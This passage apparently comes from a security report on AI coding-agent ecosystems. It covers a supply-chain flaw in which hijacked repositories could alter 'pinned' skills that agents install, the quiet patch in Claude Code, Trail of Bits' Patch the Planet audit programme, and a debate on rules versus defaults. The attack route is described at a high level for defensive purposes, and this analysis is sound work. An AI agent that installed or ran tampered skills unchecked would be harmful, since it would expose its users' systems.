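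An attacker first had to control the repository, either as its owner or by taking over the owner's account. That is a real obstacle, but several cases in this field began that way, including the theft of publishing tokens from Cline and LiteLLM. AIR also reports that attackers had earlier hijacked 925 skills by taking over repositories. Its headline figure of "millions of agents affected" is the number of people who use the four products, not the number attacked. AIR sells a marketplace that it describes as unaffected. It also claims to have found the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem, but others came earlier, such as the flaw in Smithery's build system.

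Users and marketplaces could follow the standard advice and still be exposed. Digital Matters notes that GitHub's documentation described a pinned installation as unaffected by later changes in the repository. Both beginners and careful companies had little reason to doubt that. AIR argues that marketplaces can reduce the risk but not remove it, because the agent performs the installation.

Anthropic fixed the flaw quickly but with little publicity. AIR informed the four makers in June, and Anthropic released the fix in Claude Code 2.1.179 on 16 June without mentioning it in the release notes. By 18 September the flaw had no CVE number, and none of the makers had published an advisory. Everyone who updated was protected without having to understand the fix. But people who read release notes to decide whether to update had no reason to hurry, and vulnerability scanners had no record to match.

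Defaults matter especially for permissions, since fewer than 1% of the agent settings files in Madatha's sample declared any limits on tools.

### Patch the Planet: paid repairs for open-source projects

The OpenClaw review described earlier was part of Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI launched with Trail of Bits on 22 June 2026. Security engineers search a project's code with OpenAI's models, check each finding by hand, and write fixes for the maintainers to accept or reject. The manual check matters because the models produce many false alarms, and volunteers already receive more reports than they can handle.

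Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that in the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects, filed 51 public issues and proposed 64 code changes, of which maintainers had accepted 37. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, fixed all eight of the flaws reported to them within hours, whereas fixes took an average of 37 days in the study of tool servers by Shi, Fu and colleagues. The difference may be partly because aiohttp's maintainers are unusually active, but a clear and verified report also saves them work.

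By November, the programme covered 72 codebases and had reported 2,055 issues. Trail of Bits lists what had happened to them:

| Status | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Awaiting a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch submitted, not yet accepted | 207 | 10% |
| Patch accepted | 472 | 23% |

Maintainers had accepted about 70% of the 679 patches written, but most issues didn't have a patch yet. Trail of Bits argues that confirming and fixing bugs now takes more effort than finding them. Its own figures support this, and volunteers without a paid engineer to help have even less time for repairs. The issue count covers all kinds of issues, so it doesn't show how many were serious.

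Maintainers apply through a short form. Those selected receive a week of an engineer's time, help with patches and six months of ChatGPT Pro. The programme is for "critical" open-source projects, and Trail of Bits addresses its invitation to people who maintain "something the world depends on". The first participants included Python, the Go programming language, the download tool cURL and the security project Sigstore. The hobby project OpenClaw qualified, but only after becoming one of the most popular projects on GitHub, and OpenAI employs its founder.

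The programme is unlikely to select a typical tool server. Even if it accepted everyone, one engineer would need about 365 years to spend a week on each of the 19,000 repositories in the TrendAI sweep. Hobbyists can still benefit indirectly, because many of their tools depend on Python and PyPI, which also took part.

Small projects can also copy some of the programme's methods without applying. Trail of Bits found that written security documentation greatly reduced false reports, especially when it explained which attacks the project was meant to withstand and how to rate their severity. Adding a file that directs AI tools to that documentation also helped. This work takes a maintainer an afternoon, rather than a week of an engineer's time.

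### Do written rules change anything?

One view is that rules fail unless someone enforces them. The specification requires servers to validate their inputs, yet surveys keep finding servers that don't. Anthropic addresses a warning to users, but skill authors can ignore it. Stanley argues in *MCP security isn’t inevitable* that registries with entry requirements can help because they "make unsafe defaults harder to ship". Stanley's main example is Microsoft's planned Windows registry of tool servers, which would require signed code, declared privileges and security testing, and would restrict silent changes to a tool's definition.

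The open servers are weaker evidence for this view than they seem. The specification makes login optional, so their owners haven't broken a rule, and the servers don't show whether people would ignore a strict one. No one knows how many servers would have a login if the specification had never mentioned OAuth. A registry can also enforce rules only on people who need the registry, and a hobbyist can usually install a tool from GitHub instead.

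The other view is that defaults and paid audits change practice even when nobody reads the rules. The audits have the clearest results, with 472 accepted patches, but only in the projects selected. Most of the evidence on defaults comes from bad ones. NemoClaw's setup exposed Ollama on machines whose owners had been told it was running locally, and the Python kit lets authors publish tools without descriptions. It is reasonable to expect good defaults to spread just as easily, but nobody measured security before and after such a change in any of these cases.

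The two views are compatible in the case of the rule on one-click installation, which is the most likely to reach beginners. It is a written requirement, but it applies to the few companies and projects that make runtimes. They turn it into a screen that every user sees, so the person installing a server doesn't have to know the rule exists.

The official kits could apply the same approach to people who write tool servers. IntuitionLabs reports that the main kits had close to half a billion downloads a month in July 2026, and few authors build a server without one. If the kits blocked authors from publishing a tool without a description, or from starting an HTTP server without a login unless they explicitly turned the login off, beginners would learn the rule while writing their first server. Anthropic objected to changing how the kits start programs on the grounds that the application's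 developer must decide what to allow. That objection is weaker here, because the author could still turn the login off and a missing description is rarely a deliberate choice.
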